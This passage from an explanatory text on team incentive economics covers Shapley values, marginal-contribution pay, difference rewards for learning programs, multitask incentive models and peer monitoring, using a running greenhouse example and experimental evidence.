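With the square-root formula, each member's payment comes to half the output whatever the two efforts are. The neighbours could therefore make the payments without measuring effort, by splitting the output equally, but they would lose the incentive that a fixed rate per unit gives. If someone counts Ada's work and pays her 0.75 per unit, an extra unit earns her about what it adds to output. Under an equal split, it earns her only about 0.375. Wicksteed's workers face a rate set by the market, so they gain by supplying more units, provided the employer can count them. Where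 effort is hidden, nobody can pay by the unit, and Holmström's theorem still applies.

### The Shapley value

The HET Website also gives the example of a field that yields 10 with one labourer, 18 with two and 24 with three. The third labourer adds only 6, but if the three are identical, nobody can say which of them is the third. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with this by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join.

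The calculation begins with v(S), the amount that a group S could produce without the others. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, lines up the members in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and lets P be the set of members ahead of member i. The Shapley value of i is the average amount that i adds on joining:

φᵢ = E[v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

Suppose Ada owns the greenhouse. She makes £300 alone, £900 with Ben, £600 with Dan and £1,200 with both. Without her, Ben and Dan make nothing.

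| Order of joining | Ada adds | Ben adds | Dan adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Dan | £300 | £600 | £300 |
| Ada, Dan, Ben | £300 | £600 | £300 |
| Ben, Ada, Dan | £900 | £0 | £300 |
| Ben, Dan, Ada | £1,200 | £0 | £0 |
| Dan, Ada, Ben | £600 | £600 | £0 |
| Dan, Ben, Ada | £1,200 | £0 | £0 |
| Average | £750 | £300 | £150 |

Each row adds up to £1,200, so the averages do too, whatever the returns to scale.

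Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, lists four conditions, or axioms, that the Shapley value satisfies:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to what the whole team produces. This is budget balance and has nothing to do with efficient effort.
- Symmetry: two members who would add the same amount to every group of the others receive the same pay.
- Dummy player: a member who adds to every group only what he could make alone receives that amount.
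- Additivity: the pay for two projects together is the sum of the pay for each.

According to Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The Shapley value*, no other rule satisfies all four axioms (they use a version of the third in which a member who adds nothing receives nothing). Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that a single condition can replace the last two. This condition requires that a member's pay not fall if what that member adds to each possible group rises or stays the same.

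The axioms make the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide output, but there are other reasonable ways to measure contribution. Shapley compared it with competitive wages in a model of peasants working a landlord's field. With the yields above and three peasants, each would earn a competitive wage of 6, leaving the landlord 6. The Shapley value gives the landlord 13, the average of 0, 10, 18 and 24, and leaves each peasant about 3.67. Both methods divide the full 24 using marginal contributions, but the Shapley value gives the peasants less because it includes orders in which they arrive before the landlord and have no field to work.

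### Fair shares and incentives

A fair division may not give people a reason to work. Suppose a project is worth 10 if two members both work and nothing otherwise, and the work costs the first member 6 and the second 1. Each adds 0 when joining first and 10 when joining second, so the Shapley value gives them 5 each. The first member would lose 1 by working and so quits, and the team loses a surplus of 3. If they agree on shares of 7 and 3 instead, they net 1 and 2 after costs, and neither gains by quitting. Young's condition ensures that a member's pay doesn't fall when the member becomes more useful, but the rise in pay may still be smaller than the cost of the work.

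The equal shares fail because they ignore costs. If the members apply the Shapley value to the surplus of 3, each should end up with 1.5 after costs, which means payments of 7.5 and 2.5. Both then work, but setting these payments requires knowing each member's cost, which each has a reason to exaggerate.

Shapley shares can also lead to too much work. Suppose a two-member team's project is worth 10 if at least one member works, and working costs each of them 3. The surplus is highest, at 7, when only one works. If the team can see who works and applies the Shapley value to those who do, a lone worker gets 10, two workers get 5 each, and an idle member gets nothing. Each member is then better off working whatever the other does, so both work and the surplus is only 4. Splitting the 10 equally regardless of who worked would allow an efficient outcome in which only one member works, but few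 people would call it fair, since the worker finishes with 2 and the idle member with 5.

In *Inefficiency and complementarity in sharing games*, Courtney and Marschak (2009) study this kind of waste, which they call squandering, under rules that base pay only on revenue. When efforts are complements, no member squanders at an inefficient equilibrium under a wide class of such rules. When efforts are sufficiently strong substitutes, squandering occurs in a class of two-player games, so group production does not always lead to too little effort.

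In *Efficiency and the Redistribution of Welfare*, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2012) study how much total value can be lost when people divide limited effort among several projects and are paid Shapley shares. If effort has diminishing returns, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible total value. This is because members add least when they join last, so the Shapley share, which averages over all joining orders, pays them at least their marginal contribution. The model assumes effort has no disutility, so the guarantee covers how people divide their effort among projects and does not apply to people who would rather work less.

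With complementary efforts there is no such guarantee, because everyone may stay away from a project that needs them all. Letting people change plans together only partly solves this. Suppose ten people are all essential to a project worth £1,000. However they divide the money, at least one gets no more than £100, and that person would leave for a solo job worth £101. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that teams with strong complementarities should stay small.

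### Paying for the difference a member makes

When either member can do the whole project, a second worker adds nothing to the output. If the team paid each member only what it would lose without that member's work, the second worker would earn nothing and rest. This payment is the member's marginal contribution, and it belongs to a wider family of rules that pay member i

x(a) − hᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where x(a) is the joint output and hᵢ can depend on the other members' efforts a₋ᵢ but not on i's own.

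Member i's payoff, net of the cost of effort, is x(a) − vᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(a₋ᵢ). When i alone changes effort, hᵢ and the other members' costs stay the same, so i's payoff changes by exactly as much as the team's surplus.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looked for pay rules that would lead a conglomerate's division managers to report their information accurately and make the best decisions for the whole company. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the principle behind his solution as charging people for the costs their choices impose on others, or paying them for the benefits. For example, if one bidder values a painting at £80 and another at £50, the first should win it and pay £50, which is what the other bidder loses by not getting it.

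These payments often do not balance the budget. In the original greenhouse, they would be £700 each for a crop worth £1,200. In the example with Dan, the marginal contributions to the full team are £1,200 for Ada, £600 for Ben and £300 for Dan, a total of £2,100. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the extreme case, in which everyone is essential, so the team would owe each member the entire output, as with the seedlings and planters.

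In the original greenhouse, a fixed charge of £100 each would bring the total payments down to £1,200 when both neighbours are careful. But suppose Ben becomes careless and the crop sells for £500. Ada's care has added £300 and Ben has added nothing, so after the charges Ada receives £200 and Ben owes £100. The neighbours together receive a net £100, and the other £400 goes to an outsider, who has the same motive as Carla to pay someone to shirk.

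The price also gives too little information to apply this rule, since at £500 nobody can tell whether Ada or Ben should get the £300. Kirstein and Cooter's contract, which belongs to the same family but sets hᵢ at a constant, can be applied knowing only the price. It pays everyone the whole output less a fixed fee. If the fee is £500, each neighbour gets £700 when both are careful, just as before. But the contract gives up on rewarding Ada for her care when Ben lapses.

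Aligning each member's interests with the team's also doesn't guarantee a good result. Both neighbours could remain careless, like the couple who share their money, because neither gains by changing alone.

The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer applied similar rules to systems of learning programs. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they define a component's "wonderful life utility", which resembles the loss to the whole system if the component had never existed. Researchers now usually call such rewards difference rewards. To calculate one, the designer sets the component's action to a fixed value, leaves the other components' actions unchanged and recalculates the system's score. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that the reward stays aligned with the system's score whichever fixed value the designer picks.

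The calculation requires a formula for the score and enough knowledge of the other components' actions to apply the formula, but not a forecast of how those components would have reacted.

A common reward, which gives every component the whole score, is also aligned and needs no such calculation, but a component may be unable to detect its own effect on the score. Suppose a hundred components each add an amount that varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The total from the other 99 then has a standard deviation of about 10, which hides an improvement of 1 by any single component. A difference reward subtracts the others' part. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) also objects that a common reward in a large communications network would require telling every router the entire network's throughput at every step. The programs in these systems pursue whatever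 reward the designer sets, so the reward is meant to help them learn and need not compensate them for tedious work.

### The cost of testing every group

Finding the marginal contributions of n members takes n + 1 output figures, one for the full team and one with each member missing. Exact Shapley values generally require the output of every possible group, and there are 2ⁿ of those, counting the empty one. If each test takes a second, the time grows as follows:

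| Members | Groups | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | 34 years |

Sampling makes the problem manageable. Because the Shapley value is an average over random orders, one can estimate it by drawing some orders at random and averaging what each member adds. A thousand orders of 30 members take about 30,000 tests, or a little over eight hours. In the example with Dan, the typical error in Ada's £750 would be about £38 after 100 draws and £4 after 10,000. The estimates always add up to the team's output, because the members' contributions in each order add up to it.

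Sampling reduces the number of tests but still requires knowing what smaller groups would produce. A designer can rerun a computer program with some parts switched off, but Ada and Ben can't repeat the same summer without Dan. And if a member's effort is hidden, good test results don't show that he will work as hard once the tests are over.

### Bonuses when colleagues affect one another

An owner can also set pay by how strongly the team responds to incentives, without attributing each year's output to anyone. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, consider an owner who wants the largest profit, sees only a result that depends partly on luck and cannot fine anyone. The chance of each result depends on a single measure of team performance, which rules out most schemes for detecting who shirked. At the best contract, three quantities multiplied together give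 the same product for everyone who receives incentive pay:

- the member's marginal productivity;
- the member's centrality, or how much the team's performance improves after everyone has reacted to a slightly stronger incentive for that member;
- the member's responsiveness to money, which is lower for people who value an extra pound less or whose effort becomes costly more quickly.

Centrality matters because a bonus for one person can motivate others. If a bigger bonus leads Ada to work harder, and her work makes Ben's more productive, Ben gains more from each hour and works harder too, although his bonus has not changed. His extra work then strengthens Ada's incentive. If their efforts are substitutes, a bigger bonus for Ada gives Ben a reason to do less.

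Suppose Ada, Ben and Dan are risk-neutral and would be equally productive alone. Ada's work complements Ben's and Dan's equally strongly, while Ben's and Dan's have no effect on each other. Dasaratha and colleagues find that, in this simple case, if you add up the bonuses of a worker's colleagues, weighting each by the strength of the complementarity between the two workers, the total should be the same for everyone who works. Only Ada's bonus counts towards Ben's total and Dan's, while both of their bonuses count towards hers, so Ada's bonus should equal theirs combined. She gets half of the bonus money and they get a quarter each.

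Making two people's efforts more complementary can even reduce one person's bonus under the best contract, because the owner may shift pay towards the more central of the two. Pay should be more equal when the whole team's efforts complement one another, and should go mainly to the most productive members when people can easily replace each other. In one numerical example, an owner who ignores strong spillovers misses most of the potential profit.

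These bonuses do not generally lead to efficient effort, because the owner keeps part of the output and effort is hidden. But they show that the owner can create useful incentives without attributing a particular result to particular people. She needs to know how performance responds to small changes in each member's effort, and how those changes affect what everyone else's effort adds. Dasaratha and colleagues suggest that she could in principle estimate this from data on how output changes with people's actions, so someone would have to observe those actions for at least a while.

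## Incentives when only some contributions are measured

Even when part of each team member's work can be observed, the rest usually goes unrecorded. Suppose Ada owns the greenhouse and employs Ben. She can count the seedlings he plants, but not the times he helps Dan, warns her about blight, mends a vent or tries an unfamiliar variety. Most teams don't measure help, warnings, upkeep or exploration, all of which take time from measured work. If Ada pays Ben by the seedling, he may plant more and do less of everything else.

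Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay a worker when she has noisy measures of only some of the worker's tasks. The worker spreads effort over the tasks at a personal cost C, and the employer receives a benefit B. She pays a fixed wage plus a constant rate for each measured unit. The worker is risk-averse and the employer is risk-neutral.

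### The best rate for a single task

Suppose planting is Ben's only task, and Ada's measure of it equals his effort plus luck with a variance of σ². At a bonus rate of α, he works until another unit of effort would cost him α. The bonus also makes his income uncertain, which is as bad for him as losing rα²σ²/2, where r is his aversion to risk. The rate that gives the two of them the largest joint surplus is

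α = B′/(1 + rC″σ²).

Here B′ is the value of another unit of effort and C″ is how fast the cost of a further unit rises. If Ben is indifferent to risk or Ada's measure is exact, he should receive the full value of what he adds. When C″ is high, a higher rate exposes him to more risk but leads to little extra work. If B′, C″ and rσ² are all 1, the best rate is 0.5.

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström defends a constant rate with the example of a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Once she has reached it, or has no hope of doing so, she does better to save her remaining sales for next month. A constant rate gives her the same reward for the next sale however much she has already sold. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that such a rate is optimal in a model where workers watch their results and adjust as they go.

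### Adding a task that nobody can measure

Now suppose that Ben should also check the plants for disease, and that Ada cannot tell whether he does. Planting tires him and uses up his day, which makes checking more costly. If he would do some of both tasks anyway, the best rate for planting becomes

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values of another unit of planting and of checking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the cost of a further unit of each task rises as Ben does more of it, and C₁₂ is the amount an extra unit of planting adds to the cost of a further unit of checking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of checking he gives up for each extra unit of planting. If both tasks are worth 1 a unit and he gives up half a unit of checking, the extra planting is worth only 0.5 net of the lost checking, so Ada should pay 0.5 for it even if she can measure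 it exactly. If planting made checking easier, perhaps because he was already bending over the plants, she should pay more than she would for planting alone.

In most of their applications, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that cost depends only on total effort, so a unit of planting displaces a unit of checking. They also assume that people will do some work without a bonus. Suppose that for a fixed wage Ben would willingly supply one unit of effort in total, divided between planting and checking as Ada asks. A total effort of T costs him (T − 1)²/2. If he does t₁ units of planting and t₂ of checking, the crop is worth 2√(t₁t₂), so it is worth nothing unless he does both.

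| Bonus for planting | Planting | Checking | Value of crop | Cost to Ben | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

Even a small bonus for planting makes an hour of planting pay better than an hour of checking, so Ben stops checking and disease destroys the crop. Charging him for planting would fail too, because he would then only check. Ada therefore does best by paying no bonus, even if she measures planting exactly and Ben doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home improvement contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder rushing to meet a deadline might neglect details that the owner cannot easily check.

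A fixed wage still yields less than the efficient surplus of 1.5, which requires a full unit of each task. It also works only because Ben is willing to do some work without a bonus. A worker who did only the tasks that earned a bonus would produce no crop under either arrangement.

If Ada can wait until the crop is sold, she can pay Ben a share of the price, which depends on both tasks. With half the price and no bonus, he does 0.75 units of each task and the surplus is 1.375. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for planting now raises the surplus to 1.39, because he works harder overall and shifts his effort only slightly towards planting. A bonus of 0.5 shifts his effort too far towards planting, and the surplus drops to 1.29.

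Suppose a team has ten people like Ben, who each add their own part to the output and receive a tenth of it. The same bonus of 0.1 would lead each of them to plant about 2.6 times as much as they check, and would lower the surplus per person from 1.095 to 1.03. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against rewarding individual projects when people also contribute to a joint effort that nobody can divide among them, and on these figures the risk grows with the size of the team.

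### Measures that count the wrong work

Some measures include effort that adds nothing to output. George Baker argued in 1992 that a good measure must respond to each kind of effort in the same proportions as output does. In Holmström's version of the problem, the employer values only e₁ but can measure only e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is effort spent on making the figures look better. If each kind of effort costs e²/2, a worker paid α per unit of the measure supplies α of both. The surplus, which is e₁ minus the cost of both efforts, is then α − α², and it peaks at 0.25 when α is 0.5. A measure that counted only e₁ would allow a surplus of 0.5, so half the possible surplus is lost even without luck or risk aversion.

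When costs take this shape, the best bonus achieves a fraction cos²θ of the efficient surplus. Here θ is the angle between two vectors, one listing the effect of each kind of effort on output and the other listing the effect of each on the measure. In Holmström's example the angle is 45 degrees and the fraction is a half. At 90 degrees the measure is useless, however precise it is. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) accordingly describes a measure by two separate quantities, its distortion and its risk.

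A measure can therefore follow output closely for years and still be a bad basis for pay. Sunny summers might bring both more flowers and a better crop, so Ada finds a strong correlation between them. But if she pays Ben by the flower, he can stop pruning, which gives her more flowers and worse tomatoes.

The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch managers demanding sales goals and measured their performance daily. Holmström recounts that some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

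### Protecting the unmeasured work

Ada can keep a strong bonus for planting if someone else does the checking. Suppose she also employs Dan, who has the same attitude to work as Ben. If both men do both tasks for a fixed wage, together they supply one unit of each and the surplus is 2. If Dan only checks, still for a fixed wage, and Ben only plants, for a bonus of 0.75, Ben plants 1.75 units. The crop is worth 2.65 and Ben's extra effort costs 0.28, so the surplus is about 2.36.

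Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a job made up of many small tasks split between two workers. One worker should take all the tasks that are hard to measure and the other all the tasks that are easy to measure, even if both are equally good at every task. The worker with the measurable tasks should get stronger incentives and work harder. They admit that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to split up work, since a worker who assembles clocks quickly, for example, cannot leave it to a colleague to assemble them carefully.

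Upkeep depends partly on who owns the equipment. If Ada owns the greenhouse, a strong bonus for output encourages Ben to neglect it. If Ben owns it, he bears the loss from neglect, and he may need a strong reward for output to keep him from being too careful with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find this pattern in fast food. Franchisees, who own their outlets, paid the parent company at most 10 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically received no explicit incentive. Franchisees also differ from managers in wealth and ambition, so ownership may not fully explain the difference in incentives.

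Ada can also limit what else Ben does during the day. If she cannot measure his work well, she can offer only a weak bonus, which makes his private business more tempting. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that rules should be strictest where performance is hardest to measure, and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this difficulty. A salesperson on commission, for example, can have more freedom to make personal calls than a clerk on a fixed wage. An employer may even be right to ban the more valuable of two private activities, if people would spend too long on it.

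Ada's remaining option is to measure checking as well. If she could measure it exactly, she could pay a rate of 1 for each task. Ben would have no reason to prefer either task, and the surplus would reach 1.5. If her measure of checking were noisy, with rσ² equal to 1, she would have to lower both rates to 0.5, because a higher rate for planting would draw him away from checking. The surplus would then be 1.25, before subtracting the cost of measurement.

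A manager's opinion can account for contributions that no figure records, but an employer who promises a bonus based on opinion can later refuse to pay it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that more accurate figures can allow a firm to rely more on opinion. They make the working relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise.

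### Helping a colleague

Ada has to tie some of her other worker Dan's pay to Ben's results to give Dan a reason to help Ben. Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, finds that an employer should want either a clear division of labour or substantial help, rather than a little help. Suppose the first hour of help costs Dan £10, and his stake in Ben's results would earn him only £8 for it. He won't help, but his income will still depend partly on Ben's luck. A stake large enough to buy any help exposes him to considerable risk, so it is worth paying for only if he helps a lot.

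Itoh reaches a more favourable conclusion about teamwork in a second paper, *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991). He assumes that one worker's luck is unrelated to the other's, that each task has diminishing returns, and that a little work on a second task is almost no burden, however busy the worker is with the first. The employer then does best to make both workers responsible for both tasks. Ben does less when Dan helps him, as in ordinary free riding, but Ben's last units of effort were the most expensive to motivate, and the employer saves more on those than she loses. Holmstrom and Milgrom reached the opposite result, that no two people should share responsibility for a task, because in their model any help takes attention from the helper's own work.

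Paying two workers based on how they compare with each other removes much of the luck from their pay if the same weather affects both, but it discourages help. Dan has no reason to stop and warn Ben about blight, just as an AI agent might not stop its own task to warn another. He may even gain from sabotage, like the competing workers in Dai and Toikka's example. Itoh finds that comparisons are worth using only when the two workers' luck is closely related. If the employer cannot keep the workers apart and the tasks are about equally hard to motivate, she should never use comparisons.

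### Evidence from factories and schools

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in Fujian, China. The firms normally inspected quality only lightly and could not trace a faulty item to the person who made it. The researchers temporarily offered some workers a quantity bonus worth about 40 per cent of base pay, and secretly hired inspectors to check every item and record who had made it.

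Under the bonus, output per hour rose by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. Nearly all of both increases came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29 per cent and defect rate by 97 per cent. Workers already on piece rates raised their output by only 3.7 per cent, with no statistically significant increase in defects. The lack of a significant increase is weak evidence that the bonus did not harm the quality of their work, because they hardly sped up. They had probably settled on a trade-off between speed and care that suited them before the experiment began.

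Quality has suffered less where someone could observe it. Hossain and List studied one of the same factories in 2012, using tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no sign that a bonus for quantity made the work worse. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment at an economics journal that paid referees to submit their reports on time. The reports arrived faster, and the referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their anonymous comments to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. In a well-known study of windscreen fitters on piece rates, workers had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own expense, so the firm in effect penalized poor quality.

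Holmström and Milgrom's main example is teachers, because tests measure basic skills better than curiosity or clear writing. The worst outcomes involve cheating. Holmström cites an investigation in Atlanta which found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test. But Hong and colleagues review trials in Kenya and India which found that performance pay improved the rewarded results without harming the others.

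Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, compared two kinds of performance pay in 230 Pakistani schools. Some teachers received raises based on their pupils' test scores and others on a manager's assessment. A control group got a flat raise of about 7 per cent, according to the trial's registration, *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers* (Andrabi and Brown, 2019). Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils did worse on other outcomes when raises depended on test scores than when they depended on a manager's assessment. Teachers' attendance was better under the managers' assessments, and their teaching was worse under the test-based scheme.

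## Monitoring and punishment by fellow team members

Team members can often see each other's effort when their employer cannot. If Ben and Dan work side by side in Ada's greenhouse, each can see whether the other checks the plants for disease, while Ada sees only the crop. They could keep each other working and save her the cost of a central monitor like Carla. But this works only if each has a reason to care whether the other shirks and a way to make shirking unpleasant.

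### Peer pressure

In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, published in 1992, Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear added a term for peer pressure to the payoff of each member of a partnership. With equal shares, member i ends up with

x(a)/n − vᵢ(aᵢ) − Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the discomfort that colleagues' disapproval or a bad conscience causes, measured in money. It can depend on i's effort, on everyone else's effort and on how closely colleagues watch. Member i stops adding effort when

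vᵢ′(aᵢ) = (1/n) · ∂x/∂aᵢ − ∂Pᵢ/∂aᵢ.

If working harder reduces the discomfort, the last term adds to the incentive and effort rises.

In the earlier team of ten, output is the sum of efforts and an effort of a costs a²/2. Under equal shares, each member works at 0.1 and ends up with 0.095. If everyone expects an effort of 1, and each unit of shortfall feels as bad as losing 0.3, each member works at 0.4 and ends up with 0.14 after subtracting 0.08 for the work and 0.18 for the discomfort. If the pressure were three times as strong, they would all work at 1, feel no discomfort and reach full efficiency.

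But pressure can also leave everyone worse off. If the ten people expect an effort of 1.5 from one another, and a unit of shortfall again feels like losing 0.3, they still work at 0.4. The discomfort rises to 0.33, which leaves each of them with −0.01. The team produces four times as much as without pressure, but its members would be happier if there were none. Kandel and Lazear warn that more effort does not necessarily increase welfare.

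"Peer Pressure and Partnerships" (Kandel and Lazear, 1992) distinguishes guilt, which people feel even if nobody knows what they did, from shame, which they feel only if others find out. Guilt can therefore work when effort is completely hidden, but the team has to recruit people who will feel it or build its members' loyalty beforehand. Shame requires colleagues to see what each person does. If ten people farm a field together and know only that the crop was poor, they can't tell who is to blame.

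Peer pressure also depends on how the team is paid. If Ben earns a fixed wage, he loses nothing when Dan rests and has little reason to complain. If he earns a share of the crop, he has a reason, though a small one if the team is large.

### Who will do the punishing

Suppose all ten people work at an effort of 1 until Dan cuts his to 0.1. His colleagues lose 0.09 each, or 0.81 in total. One of them could get him back to work by starting a quarrel, but would lose 0.2 by doing so. The quarrel would benefit the team as a whole, since Dan's return to work would raise the surplus by about 0.4. But whoever starts it loses 0.2 to recover 0.09, so everyone waits for someone else to do it.

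Punishing a shirker benefits the whole team but burdens the punisher, so members are tempted to leave it to others. Economists call this second-order free riding. The team could also punish members who fail to punish, but that would burden the punishers too, and the same temptation would return.

Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, study workers who deal with each other repeatedly. A worker who sees a colleague shirk can punish the colleague by shirking too, which saves effort rather than requiring it.

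Suppose that each week Ada gives Ben one task and Dan another. A task has an 80 per cent chance of success if the worker tries and a 40 per cent chance if he doesn't, and trying costs him £40. Ada sees which tasks succeed but not who tries, and she can't fine anyone. Ben and Dan can see each other work.

If Ada pays each man for his own success, the bonus must be at least £100, because trying raises his chance of earning it by 40 percentage points. That costs her £80 a week per worker on average. She could instead pay each of them £100 only when both tasks succeed:

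| Who tries | Chance that both succeed | Ben's payoff | Dan's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | £24 | £24 |
| Only Ben | 32% | −£8 | £32 |
| Neither | 16% | £16 | £16 |

If they work together for only one week, both shirk. Suppose instead that after each week there is a 75 per cent chance that they will work together again, so they can expect four weeks in total. Each man tries until the other shirks, then stops trying for good. Dan can expect £96 if he always tries. If he shirks at once, he can expect £32 in the first week and £16 in each of the three weeks after that, or £80 in total. He therefore tries, and so does Ben.

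Carrying out the threat is in Ben's own interest, because once he expects Dan to shirk, he gets £16 by shirking too and would lose £8 by trying. Joint pay costs Ada £64 per worker instead of £80, even though she can measure each man's results separately. Under individual bonuses, Ben's shirking would not affect Dan's pay and so could not deter him. Arya, Fellingham and Glover similarly find in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* that a group measure gives people a reason to monitor each other and a way to punish each other.

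Even under joint pay, both men could shirk from the first week, since neither would gain by trying alone.

Yang (2003), in *Short-lived Teams with Mutual Monitoring*, raises two further objections. If the men stop trying, Ada will notice that the tasks rarely succeed together, and she may break up the team before Dan has suffered much. And if the men know which week will be their last, both will shirk in it whatever has happened before. That leaves them no threat to deter shirking in the week before, so they will shirk then too, and likewise in every earlier week.

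Yang shows that colleagues can still discipline each other on a short project if the last stages of work add the most. Suppose Ben and Dan have two weeks to build a greenhouse, and a week's work costs each of them £50. They have a 90 per cent chance of finishing if both work throughout. The chance falls to 45 per cent if one of them misses a week, to 20 per cent if they miss two weeks between them and to 5 per cent if they miss three. If neither can see what the other does, Ada must offer each a bonus of about £143 for finishing to stop him from resting for both weeks. If they can compare progress after the first week and one of them has rested, both will rest in the second. The chance of finishing then falls to 5 per cent, so a bonus of about £118 is enough to deter either from resting in the first week.

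Landeo and Spier (2015), in *Incentive Contracts for Teams*, tested a simplified version of Che and Yoo's model with 230 people at Harvard. In half of the eight versions of the game, one player acted as the employer and chose what share of the revenue to give each of two workers. A computer set the share in the other half. The revenue was 344 tokens if both worked hard, 200 if one did and 100 if neither did, and hard work cost a worker 38 tokens. In theory, a worker whose partner works hard needs a share of at least 26 per cent to work hard too if the game lasts one round, but only 17 per cent if each round has a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another.

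Workers who stayed together cooperated more, and for smaller shares, so employers earned more. Letting workers announce their plans helped pairs who met only once, but did not significantly raise employers' earnings. Workers also shirked to punish employers who made low offers, which cost the workers little. With a share of 20 per cent each, two workers who switched from hard work to shirking each gave up 10.8 tokens per round, while the employer's income fell from 206 tokens to 60.

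### Cooperation against the employer

Workers who can keep each other working can also agree to slack off together. If Ada offers a prize to whichever of Ben and Dan does better, they can agree to put in little effort and split the prize. The survey *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) concludes that an employer can benefit from agreements between workers by paying them for their joint performance, when they observe each other's effort or deal with each other repeatedly. If they can make side payments but can't see each other's effort, the employer cannot gain from their agreements, which only restrict the contracts she can use.

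*Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1991) reaches a similar conclusion about families and friends who help one another after a loss. An insurer might leave a householder to bear £200 of a £1,000 loss to give him a reason to be careful. If his friends promise to cover the £200, that reason is weaker. Their help displaces market insurance and does harm when they know no more about his behaviour than the insurer does, but it is beneficial when friends can observe one another's care perfectly, because they can then refuse to help anyone who was careless.

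Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, analyses the same question from an employer's side. The employer loses if her workers insure each other against outcomes she can also observe, because she could have offered that insurance herself but left the risk with them to motivate them. She gains if they insure each other against misfortunes she can't see, because a safer job lets her pay lower wages.

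Varian also compares a monitor who makes good work £1 less burdensome with one who makes shirking £1 more unpleasant. Both increase the incentive to work rather than shirk by £1, but the employer prefers the first because that monitor also makes the job more attractive. The employer may therefore benefit more from a colleague who helps with the work than from one who punishes shirking.

Varian's main example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to villagers in groups of four or five. Two members borrowed first, and the others could borrow only if those two kept up their payments. He cites a recovery rate of 98 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for conventional lenders, although the lenders may have had very different customers.

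Members of such a group might take a bribe to admit a bad borrower. Suppose a bank interviews one member at random and, if that person seems sound, lends £100 to everyone. A man whose project is bound to fail could offer four sound members £25 each out of his loan. Varian calculates that they will turn him away only if each of their own projects turns £100 into more than £200. If the bank lends to one member at a time and stops after a failure, about £133 is enough, because his failure could prevent them from getting their own loans.

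### Punishment in the laboratory

People may punish even when they have nothing to gain. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round. Every unit a student contributed to a common project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group gained 0.6 overall while the contributor lost 0.6. In some rounds, students could then see what the others had contributed and pay one unit to take three from another member.

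No two students were in the same group twice, so a student who punished a free rider could not benefit if that person later contributed more. Yet more than four fifths of the students punished somebody at least once. Over three quarters contributed at least 15 units in the last round with punishment, while about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it. Second-order free riding is therefore a weaker obstacle than the theory suggests, at least when punishing is cheap.

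Punishment also destroys money. Each unit spent on it in this game wipes out four units in total, and a contributed unit creates only 0.6, so each unit spent has to bring in about seven extra units of contributions to make up the loss. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Groups that could punish earned less than groups that could not in the short games, but they earned more in the long games, where contributions stayed high and people rarely had to punish anyone.

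Team members who can punish one another may choose the wrong targets, because some people also punish those who contribute the most. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, also from 2008. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston, and they were lower where high contributors were punished more.

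### Evidence from workplaces

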